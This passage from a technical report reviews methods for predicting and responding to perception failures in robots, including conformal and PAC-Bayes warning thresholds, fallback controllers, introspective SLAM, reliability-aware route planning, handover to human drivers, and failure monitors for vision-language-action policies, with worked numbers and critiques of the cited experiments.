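A slow robot needs much less warning time. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) used a small drone that takes about half a second to stop. Their predictor received 20 images a second, so it had to warn ten images before a collision.

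Smoothing uses up some of this time. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres while the predictor waits for two more frames. An even average over 50 frames covers 2.5 seconds, and without braking the car would travel the whole 75 metres in that time. Some failures also give no early sign. If the sun comes out from behind a bridge when the lorry is 40 metres away, a predictor that scores the current image can't warn in time, however accurate it is.

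Some recent papers therefore score timing as well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a time-weighted accuracy for predictors that monitor robot arms. One method that compares new inputs with familiar ones had a balanced accuracy of 0.758 on familiar tasks, but 0.632 on the time-weighted measure.

### Setting a threshold with a known limit on missed failures

Engineers can choose the warning threshold so that the probability of missing a failure has a known upper limit. The method comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques for controlling how often a model's outputs are wrong.

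Suppose a team has recorded n separate failures and the predictor has scored each one, with higher scores meaning that failure is more likely. The team chooses α, the largest share of failures it is willing to miss, and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k is the whole part of α(n + 1). The robot warns whenever a new score reaches the threshold. Sandireddy used this rule and explained the reasoning behind it.

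1. The next failure adds one more score to the n recorded ones, so there are n + 1 in all.
2. If the next failure comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking.
3. The robot misses the failure only if its score is below the k-th smallest recorded score, which puts it in one of the k lowest places.
4. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at most α because k is at most α(n + 1).

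With 99 recorded failures and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score among those failures. The robot then has at most a 5% chance of missing the next failure.

The rule works only if k is at least 1, so a team needs at least 19 failures for a 5% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With 18 failures and a 5% target, α(n + 1) is 0.95, so k is zero and the robot would have to warn all the time. At one near-crash per kilometre, the forest drone described earlier would have to fly for about three and a half hours to collect 19 failures and about 185 hours to collect 999. Several frames from the same near-crash count as one failure, because their scores are not independent.

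Nothing in the argument requires the predictor to be good. A poor one keeps the limit on missed failures by raising more false alarms.

### Luo and colleagues' test on driving and grasping

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied a slightly more cautious version of this rule to robots. They recommended collecting about 1.5 times the minimum number of failures, or about 30 for a 5% target.

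Luo and colleagues tested it on a system that should warn a driver when another road user is about to come too close. A network called Trajectron++ forecast how the road users would move, and the score was the predicted distance between them and the car. The data came from two collections of recorded drives, nuScenes and Lyft, with scenes of 20 to 25 seconds. The researchers took one trajectory from each scene, because trajectories from the same scene are related. This left only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for setting the threshold on nuScenes and about 50 on Lyft.

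Over 100 random splits of the data, the average share of missed failures stayed within the guaranteed limit. False alarms on nuScenes were well below 1% of safe examples. However, the researchers pooled and shuffled all the data before each split, so the new failures were bound to resemble the recorded ones. The experiment shows that the method works when this resemblance, its main assumption, holds, but does not test whether it holds on a new road.

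The results also varied more between divisions than Luo and colleagues suggest. They called the variance very low, at 0.0019 for a 4% target on Lyft, but that is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. It would not be unusual for one division to have almost no missed failures and another to have 8%. Some of this spread comes from the small number of unsafe examples in each test.

In their other experiment, a robot arm picked up synthetic objects, and the score was a network's estimate of how likely each grasp was to succeed. The failures here were task failures. With a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of good ones. With a 10% target, false alarms fell to 4%.

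Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's estimate with random numbers. The share of missed failures stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps. A random score is unrelated to what the robot is doing, so the system has to warn 95% of the time to miss only 5% of failures.

They also proved that too few recorded failures force a robot to raise false alarms, however good its predictor is. For warning rules that use only the ranking of the scores, with T recorded failures and a target of α, the false alarm rate is at least

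1 − (1 + T)α.

If a robot has nine recorded failures and sets its warning threshold at the lowest of their scores, it may still miss up to 10% of failures. It can reach a 5% target only by also warning at random in half of the cases below the threshold.

The guarantee still holds when failures become more or less common, because the threshold depends only on the recorded failures. A team can therefore seek out failures to record without correcting for how often they normally occur, although it would need that correction to get calibrated probabilities. Precision does fall when failures become rarer.

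### Farid and colleagues' stronger guarantee

Farid and colleagues objected that a conformal guarantee holds on average over all the sets of failures a team might have recorded, but a real team has only one. With 19 recorded failures and a 5% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The robot will miss more than 10% of future failures if none of the 19 comes from the lowest-scoring tenth of all possible failures, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 99 recorded failures, the chance of missing more than 10% falls to about 2.5%.

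Their alternative uses PAC-Bayes theory, which gives a limit that holds with high probability for the particular training set a team has. The team trains a whole distribution of possible predictors and draws one from it. With probability 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

N is the number of training environments, such as different arrangements of obstacles. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution after training on these environments and a starting distribution, which the team fixes beforehand using other data. With δ at 1%, the square root adds at least 2.2 percentage points to the training error for 10,000 environments and at least 19.5 points for 100.

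Farid and colleagues trained predictors in simulation for a drone avoiding obstacles and an arm lifting mugs. They used 20,000 simulated environments for each drone setting and 10,000 for each arm controller, half to fix the starting distribution and half to compute the limit. A run counted as one error if the predictor missed a failure or raised a false alarm. They then tested the predictors on real robots.

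| Robot and setting | Runs that fail without a predictor | Limit on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, randomly placed obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best controller | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle controller | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
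| Arm, worst controller | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

When the predictor stopped the drone, the researchers repeated the trial without it to see whether the drone would have crashed. This let them tell real warnings from false alarms, which was not possible in the forest flights. The predictor predicted all 11 crashes and raised 3 false alarms. With only 11 crashes, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. In the 90 arm trials, the predictors missed 2 failures.

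The drone experiment provides little evidence about perception failures. The researchers generated its depth images from the known positions of the obstacles, so the images had no glare or blur. In the harder setting, the drone crashed because obstacles were hidden from view.

A limit on total errors is a weak limit on missed failures. In the first row, if every error allowed by the 12.8% limit were a missed failure, the predictor would miss half of the crashes. Farid and colleagues invented an example in which 12.5% of runs fail and the predictor with the fewest errors never warns. They therefore derived separate limits for missed failures and false alarms, and a way to give missed failures more weight in training.

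The stronger guarantee needs more data. Luo and colleagues argued that the number of recorded failures must grow with 1/α², where α is the target miss rate, and their formula gives about 600 for a 5% target at 95% confidence. A team needs far fewer if it sets the threshold at the lowest score among its recorded failures. With n recorded failures, the chance that this threshold misses more than 5% of future failures is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. This threshold causes more false alarms because it depends on the least typical failure.

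Farid and colleagues acknowledged that all such methods are hard to use on very reliable robots. If one run in 1,000 fails, collecting 99 failures takes about 99,000 runs.

### What the guarantees assume

The conformal limit applies to the average over all failures, so the predictor may miss a much larger share of some kinds. Suppose 90% of a robot's failures happen by day, and the predictor misses 2% of those and 32% of the ones at night. It misses 5% overall, which meets a 5% target. With the same target, Sandireddy's detectors missed less than 1% of images with both fire and smoke, but more than 8% of images with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. A team can set a separate threshold for each condition, but it then needs at least 19 recorded failures in each to meet a 5% target.

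Failures can also happen at the same time. Luo and colleagues noted that the limit may reassure a single driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but is less reassuring for a company with many cars. If fog covers a city, the predictor can miss the same failure across the whole fleet in one morning.

The limit does not guarantee any warning time. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee from single moments to whole drone flights. They set the threshold using the moment at which each flight first became unsafe. If the predictor would warn at that moment in 95% of unsafe flights, it warns at some point in at least 95% of them, but the warning may come only at that moment. They suggested marking a point several steps earlier as unsafe to build some warning time into the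 guarantee.

Their method needs little data. In one test, a researcher on the team watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The team repeatedly set a threshold from 30 of those 45 and tested it on the rest, and the average share of missed failures stayed within the limit. Because one person did all the labelling, the predictor learned that person's idea of an unsafe flight.

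A similar guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A team sets the threshold from successful runs, which are easy to collect, so that at most a share α of new successful runs triggers a warning. Park and colleagues used this approach, and so did Agia in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). To meet both limits, a team needs a threshold low enough to keep missed failures within their limit and high enough to do the same for false alarms. Such a threshold exists only if the predictor separates failed runs from successful ones well enough.

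### Keeping the limit when conditions change

All these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues calculated how much the limit weakens when they do not. They measured the change by d, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. With N recorded failures, the share of missed failures is at most

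α + (2d − d²) × N/(N + 1).

Suppose a predictor has a 5% target and 25 recorded failures, and one failure in ten now happens in snow, which is absent from the recordings. Then d is 0.1 and the limit rises to about 23%. This limit is cautious, because a predictor that missed every failure in snow and 5% of the rest would miss only 14.5% overall.

One test used a simulated drone that collided with pillars in two parts of a room. When the recordings included collisions in both parts, the share of missed failures stayed near 5% regardless of how often the drone flew in each part. When the recordings left out one part, the share rose steeply as the drone flew more often in that part. A change in how often known failures occur is therefore much less dangerous than a new kind of failure.

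One response is to allow for some change in advance. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives a limit that holds as long as the new conditions stay within a stated distance of the old ones. A team that wants to miss at most 5% of failures and allows for d = 0.03 could set its threshold for 2%, which takes 49 recorded failures instead of 19. If d could reach 0.05, no margin would be left. The team also has to guess the size of the change before it happens.

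Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold as the robot works instead. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) and *When World Models Lie* (2026) both use the update

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the steps. With a 5% target and λ at 0.01, each error lowers αₜ by 0.0095 and makes the system more cautious. Each correct result raises it by 0.0005, so one error in 20 leaves it unchanged. The average error rate approaches the target over a long run, whatever happens to the conditions.

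*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares the two approaches on predicting collisions with walls and other vehicles up to five steps ahead. The approach that assumes a limited change has a slightly stronger guarantee, but the adaptive approach can handle any change.

The adaptive method needs the true outcome after each step. This is easy to get when forecasting where another car will be in a second, but harder when predicting failure, because stopping on a warning usually hides whether the robot would have crashed. Farid and colleagues had to repeat their trials to find out. A long-run average also offers little protection against catastrophic failures, since the robot becomes more cautious only after it has failed to predict one.

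An adaptive threshold can also hide a change in conditions from operators. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports this for a system that answers questions from documents. When the questions changed, the miss rate roughly quadrupled with a fixed threshold but hardly moved with an adaptive one. An operator who watched only the adaptive threshold's miss rate would have had little sign of the change, so a robot with an adaptive threshold needs a separate alarm for changed conditions.

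## What robots do with a warning, and whether it helps

A team that has chosen a warning threshold still has to decide what the robot does when a score crosses it. Acting on a warning pays if

p × H × a > c.

Here p is the probability that the task fails if the robot carries on, H is the harm from that failure, a is the chance that the fallback averts the harm, and c is the loss from using the fallback, in the same units as H. The stopping rule described earlier sets a to 1, meaning that stopping always works. If a collision does 100 units of harm and a stop loses 1, the robot should stop whenever p is above about 1%. The threshold rises to 2% if the fallback works half the time, and to 10% if it works one time in ten. If it works only one time in 100, the robot gains nothing by using it, even when failure is certain.

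Suppose that perception failures would crash a drone on 20 of its next 1,000 flights. With a perfect predictor, which warns of all 20, the drone still crashes 20 times if it has no working fallback, and 15 times if its fallback works a quarter of the time. With a mediocre predictor that catches only 60% of the failures, but a fallback that works nine times in ten, it crashes about 9 times. Engineers who have a good predictor and a poor fallback should therefore work on the fallback.

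A robot may stay stuck even after a timely warning. *RESETTLE* (2026), a paper on recovery in robot arms, describes a bowl that caught against a drawer. The monitor triggered a recovery, but the corrections did not free the bowl.

### When stopping is not safe

A small robot in a corridor can usually stop without harming anyone, but a car in fast traffic often can't. Suppose the car brakes hard from 30 metres per second and the driver behind takes one second to react. The second car covers 30 metres before its brakes come on, so if it was following at 20 metres and brakes no harder than the first, it will hit the first car. If hard braking causes an equally bad collision one time in 50, that adds 2 to the penalty for stopping, and the threshold rises from 1% to 3%.

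An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, and a drone that lands as soon as its perception fails may come down in trees or on a road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this with a controller that plans a fallback before the robot needs it. Engineers first define a recovery set of states in which the robot stays safe without its camera-based perception. For a drone, this might be standing still in an empty field. At every step, the controller plans both the normal flight and a fallback that reaches the recovery set within a fixed time using only sensors that don't depend on that perception. It takes an action only if a fallback will still be possible afterwards.

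With this protection, the drone may have to take a longer route to stay near open fields, even when nothing goes wrong. Engineers also have to choose how large a perception error the normal controller should tolerate. A higher limit makes ordinary flight more cautious but triggers the fallback less often.

Sinha and colleagues used a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway to show the need for a fallback. The aircraft steered using a neural network trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. According to their paper, calibrating a warning for the new conditions took orders of magnitude fewer examples than retraining the network would have.

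Some designs give the robot several fallbacks to try in order. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no acceptable action left tries stopping, then backing up to its last good state, then replanning with more options, and finally asking a person to take over. The paper also argues that researchers should report both a robot's collision rate and how often it uses its fallbacks, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is not useful.

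The choice of fallback can matter a great deal even when the warnings stay the same. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four fallbacks under the same trigger. Holding still cut the success rate by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, without making the robot measurably safer. Two fallbacks that changed the robot's movement as little as possible raised the hazard rate by 9 to 33 percentage points compared with retreating and did not significantly improve success. The hazards did not come from perception failures, but the experiment isolates the effect of the fallback, which tests of failure predictors rarely do.

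### Giving unreliable data less weight

If only part of an image is unreliable, a robot may be able to carry on by relying on the rest. *IV-SLAM* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2020) applies this idea to simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which software works out where a camera is while building a map of its surroundings. The software picks out distinctive points in each image, such as the corner of a window, and matches them with points in earlier images. It then searches for the camera positions and map that best fit the matches. Each match has a reprojection error, the distance between where a map point should appear in the image and where the software found it.

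Ordinary SLAM software assumes that these errors follow the same distribution everywhere in the image. Points on the robot's own moving shadow break this assumption, and outlier rejection cannot reliably remove them when they are the majority.

Rabiee and Biswas trained a network to predict, for every pixel, how unreliable a point there would be, as a number u between 0 and 1. The software then takes fewer points from regions with a high u. It also reduces the influence of the points it does take, through a standard formula called the Huber loss:

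penalty = e² if e ≤ δ, and 2δe − δ² if e > δ,

where e is the reprojection error relative to its expected size. The penalty grows with the square of the error up to δ and more slowly beyond it. Rabiee and Biswas made δ depend on the prediction:

δ = δ_max × (1 − u)/(1 + u).

Suppose δ_max is 3 and a point has an error of 4. If the predictor rates the point as fully reliable, δ is 3 and the penalty is 15. If u is 0.5, δ falls to 1 and the penalty to 7, so the point has less influence on the camera's estimated position. If u is 1, the software ignores the point.

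Researchers added the predictor to ORB-SLAM, a widely used program that already rejects outliers, and compared the modified version with the original on the same recordings. The recordings came from a wheeled robot that collected over 7 kilometres of data on a university campus in one week, and from a simulated car that covered more than 60 kilometres. Training and testing used separate runs. The researchers counted a failure whenever the software lost track of the camera's position because it had too few matches, then restarted it and continued the run.

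| | Ordinary ORB-SLAM | With introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot: average distance between failures | 357 m | 621 m |
| Real robot: error in estimated movement | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Simulated car: average distance between failures | 313 m | 450 m |
| Simulated car: error in estimated movement | 18.2% | 12.3% |

The distance between failures rose by 74% for the real robot and 44% for the simulated car, but the real robot's figure comes from few failures. If the test had covered all 7 kilometres, the ordinary software would have failed about 20 times and the introspective version about 11 times. The true counts are lower because some of the data was used for training. If failures were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 20 to 11 about one time in seven. The simulation gives firmer evidence because it had far more failures, up to about 190 with the ordinary software and 130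 with the introspective version.

The improvement in accuracy is probably larger than the table shows. Rabiee and Biswas could measure errors only where the software kept track of its position. The ordinary version failed more often in difficult places, so its average error leaves out more of the hard stretches.

On easier data, introspection made little difference. Neither version failed on KITTI, a standard set of recorded drives, and both had an average error of 0.77%. On EuRoC, a standard set of drone flights, both versions failed once, on the same flight, which had heavy motion blur. The average error fell from 5.6% to 4.7% with introspection, but most of the drop came from one of the eleven flights, and without that flight the averages are 4.7% and 4.4%.

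Discounting data can also cause failures. On two of the simulated drives, the introspective version lost track more often than the ordinary one. The car was turning fast, so few points stayed in view from one image to the next. The introspective version rejected doubtful points on the road surface and had nothing to replace them with. The ordinary version kept those points and continued tracking, although with large errors.

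Both versions processed the same recordings with the same underlying software, so the comparison isolates the combined effect of choosing and weighting points differently, but it does not show how much each change contributed. The software did not steer the robot in these tests, so the results measure lost tracking, not collisions. A robot that loses its position may drive into a wall, or it may stop and find its position again.

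### Choosing another route

The path-planning work described at the start of the report goes further, because the predictions changed where a robot drove. Rabiee and colleagues gave the robot a map of places and the connections between them. Each connection has an expected travel time and a probability for each kind of failure, and each kind of failure has a recovery penalty. The planner picks the route with the lowest expected total of travel time and penalties.

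Suppose the team rates a collision as equivalent to losing 1,000 seconds. A corridor that takes 60 seconds and has a 5% chance of a collision has an expected loss of 60 + 50 = 110 seconds. A detour that takes 90 seconds and has a 0.1% chance of a collision has an expected loss of 90 + 1 = 91 seconds, so the robot takes the detour.

The robot could estimate these probabilities by counting its failures in each corridor, but it would have to fail there first. Because collisions are also too rare to learn from directly, Rabiee and colleagues split the estimate, as described earlier:

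p(failure | image) = ∫ p(failure | φ) p(φ | image) dφ,

where φ stands for features of the image linked to perception errors. One network, trained with a depth camera as the supervisory sensor, finds patches where the robot's distance estimate is probably wrong. A second network receives only these patches, in their original positions on an otherwise blank image, and estimates whether they will lead to a task failure. A reflection high on a wall may be harmless, while the same reflection on the floor ahead may look like an obstacle and bring the robot to a halt. Blanking out the rest of the image prevents the network from memorising the training building. The robot accepts a warning only if another network, which examines the patches one at a time, also finds a likely cause.

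The robot combines what it sees on different trips by multiplying odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds from the latest image ÷ starting odds).

Suppose the robot starts by assuming a 1% chance of failure in every corridor. If it predicts a 60% chance from an image of one corridor, its estimate for that corridor rises to 60%. If it predicts 60% again from an image on the next trip, the estimate rises to 99.6%, because the formula treats the two images as independent evidence. But if both images show the same blank wall, the second adds very little evidence. A robot that avoids a corridor after a false alarm also has no chance to learn that the corridor was safe.

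Rabiee and colleagues compared their planner with one that counts past failures on each connection. They tested both in a 60-square-metre maze, across a whole floor of a building, and in a simulated city, none of which the robot had seen in training. The table lists the introspective planner's result first and the counting planner's second. Travel time is relative to that of a planner that knew the true probabilities, for tasks that both planners completed.

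| Test | Tasks | Tasks completed | Catastrophic failures avoided | Other failures avoided | Relative travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, real robot | 11 | 11 / 8 | 5 of 5 / 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 / 1 of 3 | 1.04 / 1.22 |
| Whole floor, real robot | 20 | 20 / 16 | 9 of 9 / 5 of 9 | none occurred | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97 / 83 | 14 of 15 / 9 of 15 | 61 of 63 / 52 of 63 | 1.00 / 1.02 |

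The researchers called a failure catastrophic if the robot could not finish the task even with human help, for example after a collision. The other failures included getting stuck in front of an obstacle that did not exist. The totals appear to be the failures of a third planner, which ignored reliability.

Of the three uses, this one has the clearest results, because a real robot drove differently and completed more tasks without taking longer. Over both real-robot tests, the counting planner left 7 of 31 tasks unfinished and the introspective planner left none. If the tasks were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, but they were not fully independent, since the robot kept meeting the same obstacles on the same floor.

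The comparison mostly measures how well a robot does in a new place. The counting planner avoids a corridor only after failing there, and 11 or 20 tasks give it little time to learn. After several hundred tasks in the same building, it would have identified most of the bad corridors, and the gap would probably be small. Rabiee and colleagues also filled the test sites with obstacles that stereo cameras handle badly, such as textureless surfaces, so the number of failures avoided does not show how many a robot would avoid in an ordinary office.

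In a separate test of whether splitting the estimate helped, the researchers trained a single network on the same data to predict task failures directly from whole images. It predicted failures about as well as the split version in the environment where both had trained, but much worse in a new one. This supports the argument for learning from plentiful perception errors first, although the test measured only predictions and the single network never chose a route.

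### What zero failures can show

The introspective planner completed all 31 real tasks, but this doesn't mean that its failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

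For the 20 tasks on the whole floor, the rule gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. For all 31 tasks, the rule gives just under 10%. A robot that fails on one task in 12 would complete 31 in a row about 7% of the time. To show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that later runs will resemble earlier ones. Twenty trips past the same glass door in the same light are closer to one observation than to twenty. Trips without a failure on one floor, however many the robot makes, are weak evidence of how it will do on a floor with different lighting.

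### Asking a person

A robot can also hand control to a person when it expects its perception to fail. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, studied when a car should do this on a route it has driven before. Their method records how often a pedestrian detector was correct at each place along the route. Each correct detection counts as a success, and each missed pedestrian or false detection as a failure.

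The method starts by treating every success rate θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k successes in n observations, its estimate of θ follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The car considers the detector to be failing if θ is below a chosen threshold τ, and it drives itself if

P(θ ≤ τ) × L_offer < P(θ > τ) × L_deny.

L_offer is the loss when the car drives itself while the detector is failing, and L_deny is the loss when it asks for help while the detector is working. If the two losses are equal, the car drives itself when the probability of failure is below one half. If L_offer is three times L_deny, the probability has to be below one quarter.

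Suppose τ is 0.6. In a place the car has never visited, the probability that the detector is failing is 60%, so the car asks for help. After one correct detection, the probability falls to 36%, and the car drives itself if the losses are equal but asks for help if they are three to one. After two correct detections, it falls to 22%, and the car drives itself in both cases. If the only detection was false, the probability of failure is 84%. The calculation treats detections as independent, so several frames of the same pedestrian can make the estimate look more certain than it is.

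Gurău and colleagues tested two kinds of record. One uses every past observation near the car's position, so the car can consult it before the journey begins. The other uses only past images that match the current view, so it leaves out images from a sunny afternoon when the car is driving at dusk. This second record should be more accurate, but it can't provide a warning until the car reaches the location.

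The researchers recorded 60 kilometres of driving in Milton Keynes, England, over eight drives of the same route in six months. They tested each drive using records from the other seven. They counted decisions on about 70,000 recorded images, and nobody took control of the car in these tests. They counted a critical error when the car would have driven itself on an image with at least one false or missing detection, and a needless request when it would have asked for help although the detector had made no mistake. A separate laser-based detector supplied the correct answers.

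The table gives results as percentages of all images, for equal losses and a threshold of 0.6. Gurău and colleagues described the critical errors as a share of only those images where the car drove itself, but the published figures add up only as shares of all images. The figures can also be used to calculate how many critical errors the car would have made if it had driven itself just as often, but at random.

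| Detector and record | Car drives itself | Critical errors | Critical errors if chosen at random | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older detector, place only | 6.6% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 51.4% |
| Older detector, place and appearance | 41.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% | 27.7% |
| Neural network, place only | 16.6% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 39.7% |
| Neural network, place and appearance | 32.7% | 14.1% | 16.6% | 30.7% |

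The records helped. With the older detector, the car made 31% fewer critical errors using the appearance record than it would have made by asking for help at random. With the neural network, it made 15% fewer. But most of the overall fall in critical errors came from driving less, which random requests for help would also have achieved. When the car with the neural network drove itself, 43% of the images still contained an error, compared with 51% of all images.

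Gurău and colleagues concluded that their method makes fewer mistakes than always driving or always asking for help. At this threshold, that is true when the method uses the appearance record. With the older detector, a car using that record was wrong on 40% of images, compared with 43% for a car that always drove itself. A car using the place-only record was wrong on 53%, mainly because it asked for help so often.

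Raising the loss from a critical error to three times that of a needless request made the car more cautious. With the neural network and the appearance record, critical errors fell from 14.1% to 7.4%, but the car drove itself on only 18% of the images, and needless requests rose to 38.6%. Its total loss per 100 images was 38.6 + 3 × 7.4, or about 61, whereas a car that always asked for help would have lost 49. At these losses, driving itself reduces the total only where fewer than a quarter of the images contain an error, but 41% of the images on which the car drove itself contained one. The threshold is probably the cause, since a τ of 0.6 lets the car accept a detector with a 70% success rate.

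Some of these errors were probably correct detections. Gurău and colleagues suspected that the neural network had found pedestrians that the laser detector missed, which their method would have counted as false detections. The figures for the older detector may therefore be more reliable than those for the neural network.

The experiment by Gurău and colleagues differs most from a working car in its assumption that a human would take over at once and drive without error. They cited research showing that a driver may need up to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to steady the vehicle. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 150 metres in 15 seconds. In one setting with the neural network, the car's decision changed every metre on average, or about ten times a second at that speed. The longest stretch of correct decisions was 55 metres.

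Under the rule at the start of this section, the chance that such a request averts harm is close to zero unless the car can give more notice. The place-only record could make this possible because it is available before the journey. A car could use it to ask a driver to take over for an entire difficult stretch, such as the approach to a dark tunnel, instead of asking metre by metre. This would reduce the number of handovers but increase the time under human control. Gurău and colleagues left stable, advance requests for later work.

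### Tests from 2025 and 2026

All three experiments used perception software that is now old, and current detectors may fail in different places and for different reasons. Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to include controlled tests of recovery after a predicted perception failure. In 2023, Antonante and colleagues noted that the failure detectors they reviewed did not assess how a failure would affect the vehicle's planned motion. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) treats detection and recovery as equally necessary for tolerating faults.

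Researchers still often test only how well a monitor detects perception failures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor should make a vehicle safer without making it less available, but it scores its monitor on validation data, with a penalty for each missed error. Such a score can show whether the monitor warned when it should have, but the vehicle never has to act on the warning.

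Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested how their method affects driving in simulation. The car used cameras and two neural networks to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, in weather that included rain and fog. The method continuously corrects the perception output instead of issuing a warning and switching to a fallback. It learns from recorded examples which true states could have produced each output. As the car drives, the method passes the most dangerous of those states to the controller.

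Suppose the perception software places the vehicle ahead at 40 metres, but in the training data the true distance for such readings ranged from 28 to 43 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance were 28 metres and slows down. If the range had been 39 to 41 metres, the correction would hardly change the car's behaviour.

With ordinary perception, the car broke a safety requirement in 45 scenarios. With the correction, it stayed safe in 33 of them (73%) and took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attributed the other 12 to errors in the learned ranges, which sometimes did not include the true state, so the controller prepared for the wrong danger. A robot does much the same when its failure predictor was not trained on the kind of failure that occurs.

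Running the same scenarios with and without the correction isolates the effect of the whole method, and the small delay shows that the car did not stay safe simply by stopping. But the correction always makes the controller more cautious, and a car that keeps a longer distance will have fewer collisions even if it cannot detect when its perception is poor. Comparing the method with a car that always subtracts a fixed margin from the measured distance, chosen to cause the same 2.8% delay, would separate the benefit of predicting poor perception from the benefit of extra caution. Random warnings would have provided a similar comparison for the forest drone.

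## Robots controlled by one learned policy

A single network, called a policy, controls many recent robot arms. It takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs movements, with no separate perception software. A policy that also follows written instructions is called a vision-language-action model. OpenVLA and π0 (pi-zero) are two widely tested examples. Such a policy usually plans a short series of movements, carries out some of them, and then plans again from new images.

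These robots produce no depth map or list of objects that engineers could check against a supervisory sensor. If the network misjudges where a cup is, the mistake is somewhere in its internal numbers, and an observer sees only the result, such as a gripper that closes beside the cup or an arm that hovers. In one simulated run in *SAFE* (Gu et al., 2025), OpenVLA missed its grasp and then went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper.

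Failure predictors for these robots therefore evaluate the whole run, and their training labels usually record only whether the task succeeded. A run that failed because the cup slipped gets the same label as one that failed because the network misjudged the cup. The results below cover all task failures, so they do not show how well a predictor detects perception failures specifically.

Researchers disagree about whether such a predictor needs examples of failure. Some argue against using them because failures are too varied to collect. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues tested a single policy for putting a square on a peg. It sometimes dropped the square early or late, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up. Others argue for using examples of failure because a general-purpose robot constantly meets new tasks, and a predictor trained only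 on successes may treat every new task as a failure.

Failed runs are easy to collect while a policy is still unreliable. Gu and colleagues report that leading policies succeeded on 30% to 60% of attempts at unfamiliar instructions. At those rates, a team could collect 30 failed runs in roughly 40 to 75 attempts.

### Learning from failed runs

Gu and colleagues trained a small network on the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it turns them into movements. When they plotted these features for one policy on ten tasks, the failing runs ended up in the same region of the plot, whatever the task. One version of their predictor keeps a running total:

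sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Here eₜ is the list of features at step t, g is the small network, and σ converts the network's output to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose this value is 0.1 at each of the first 20 steps, then 0.8 at each step after the robot drops a pot. The total is 2 at step 20 and 6 at step 25. Because the total never falls, the warning threshold has to change over time. The researchers set it from successful runs, using a conformal method that limits false alarms. Another version uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step and gives a single score between 0 and 1.

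They tested both versions in simulation with OpenVLA, π0 and its variant π0-FAST, and on a real arm with 13 tasks and 60 runs of each, half of them failures. In every test they held back some tasks from training. Across four simulated settings, the running total averaged an AUC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The policy's own confidence was much less useful than a classifier's confidence often is. For OpenVLA, four scores based on the probabilities of its chosen movements had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54 on new tasks, which is close to chance.

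The predictor takes less than a millisecond per step, but its warnings can still be late. In two of the real runs the paper illustrates, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Such an alarm can still be used to call a person, but not to prevent the failure.

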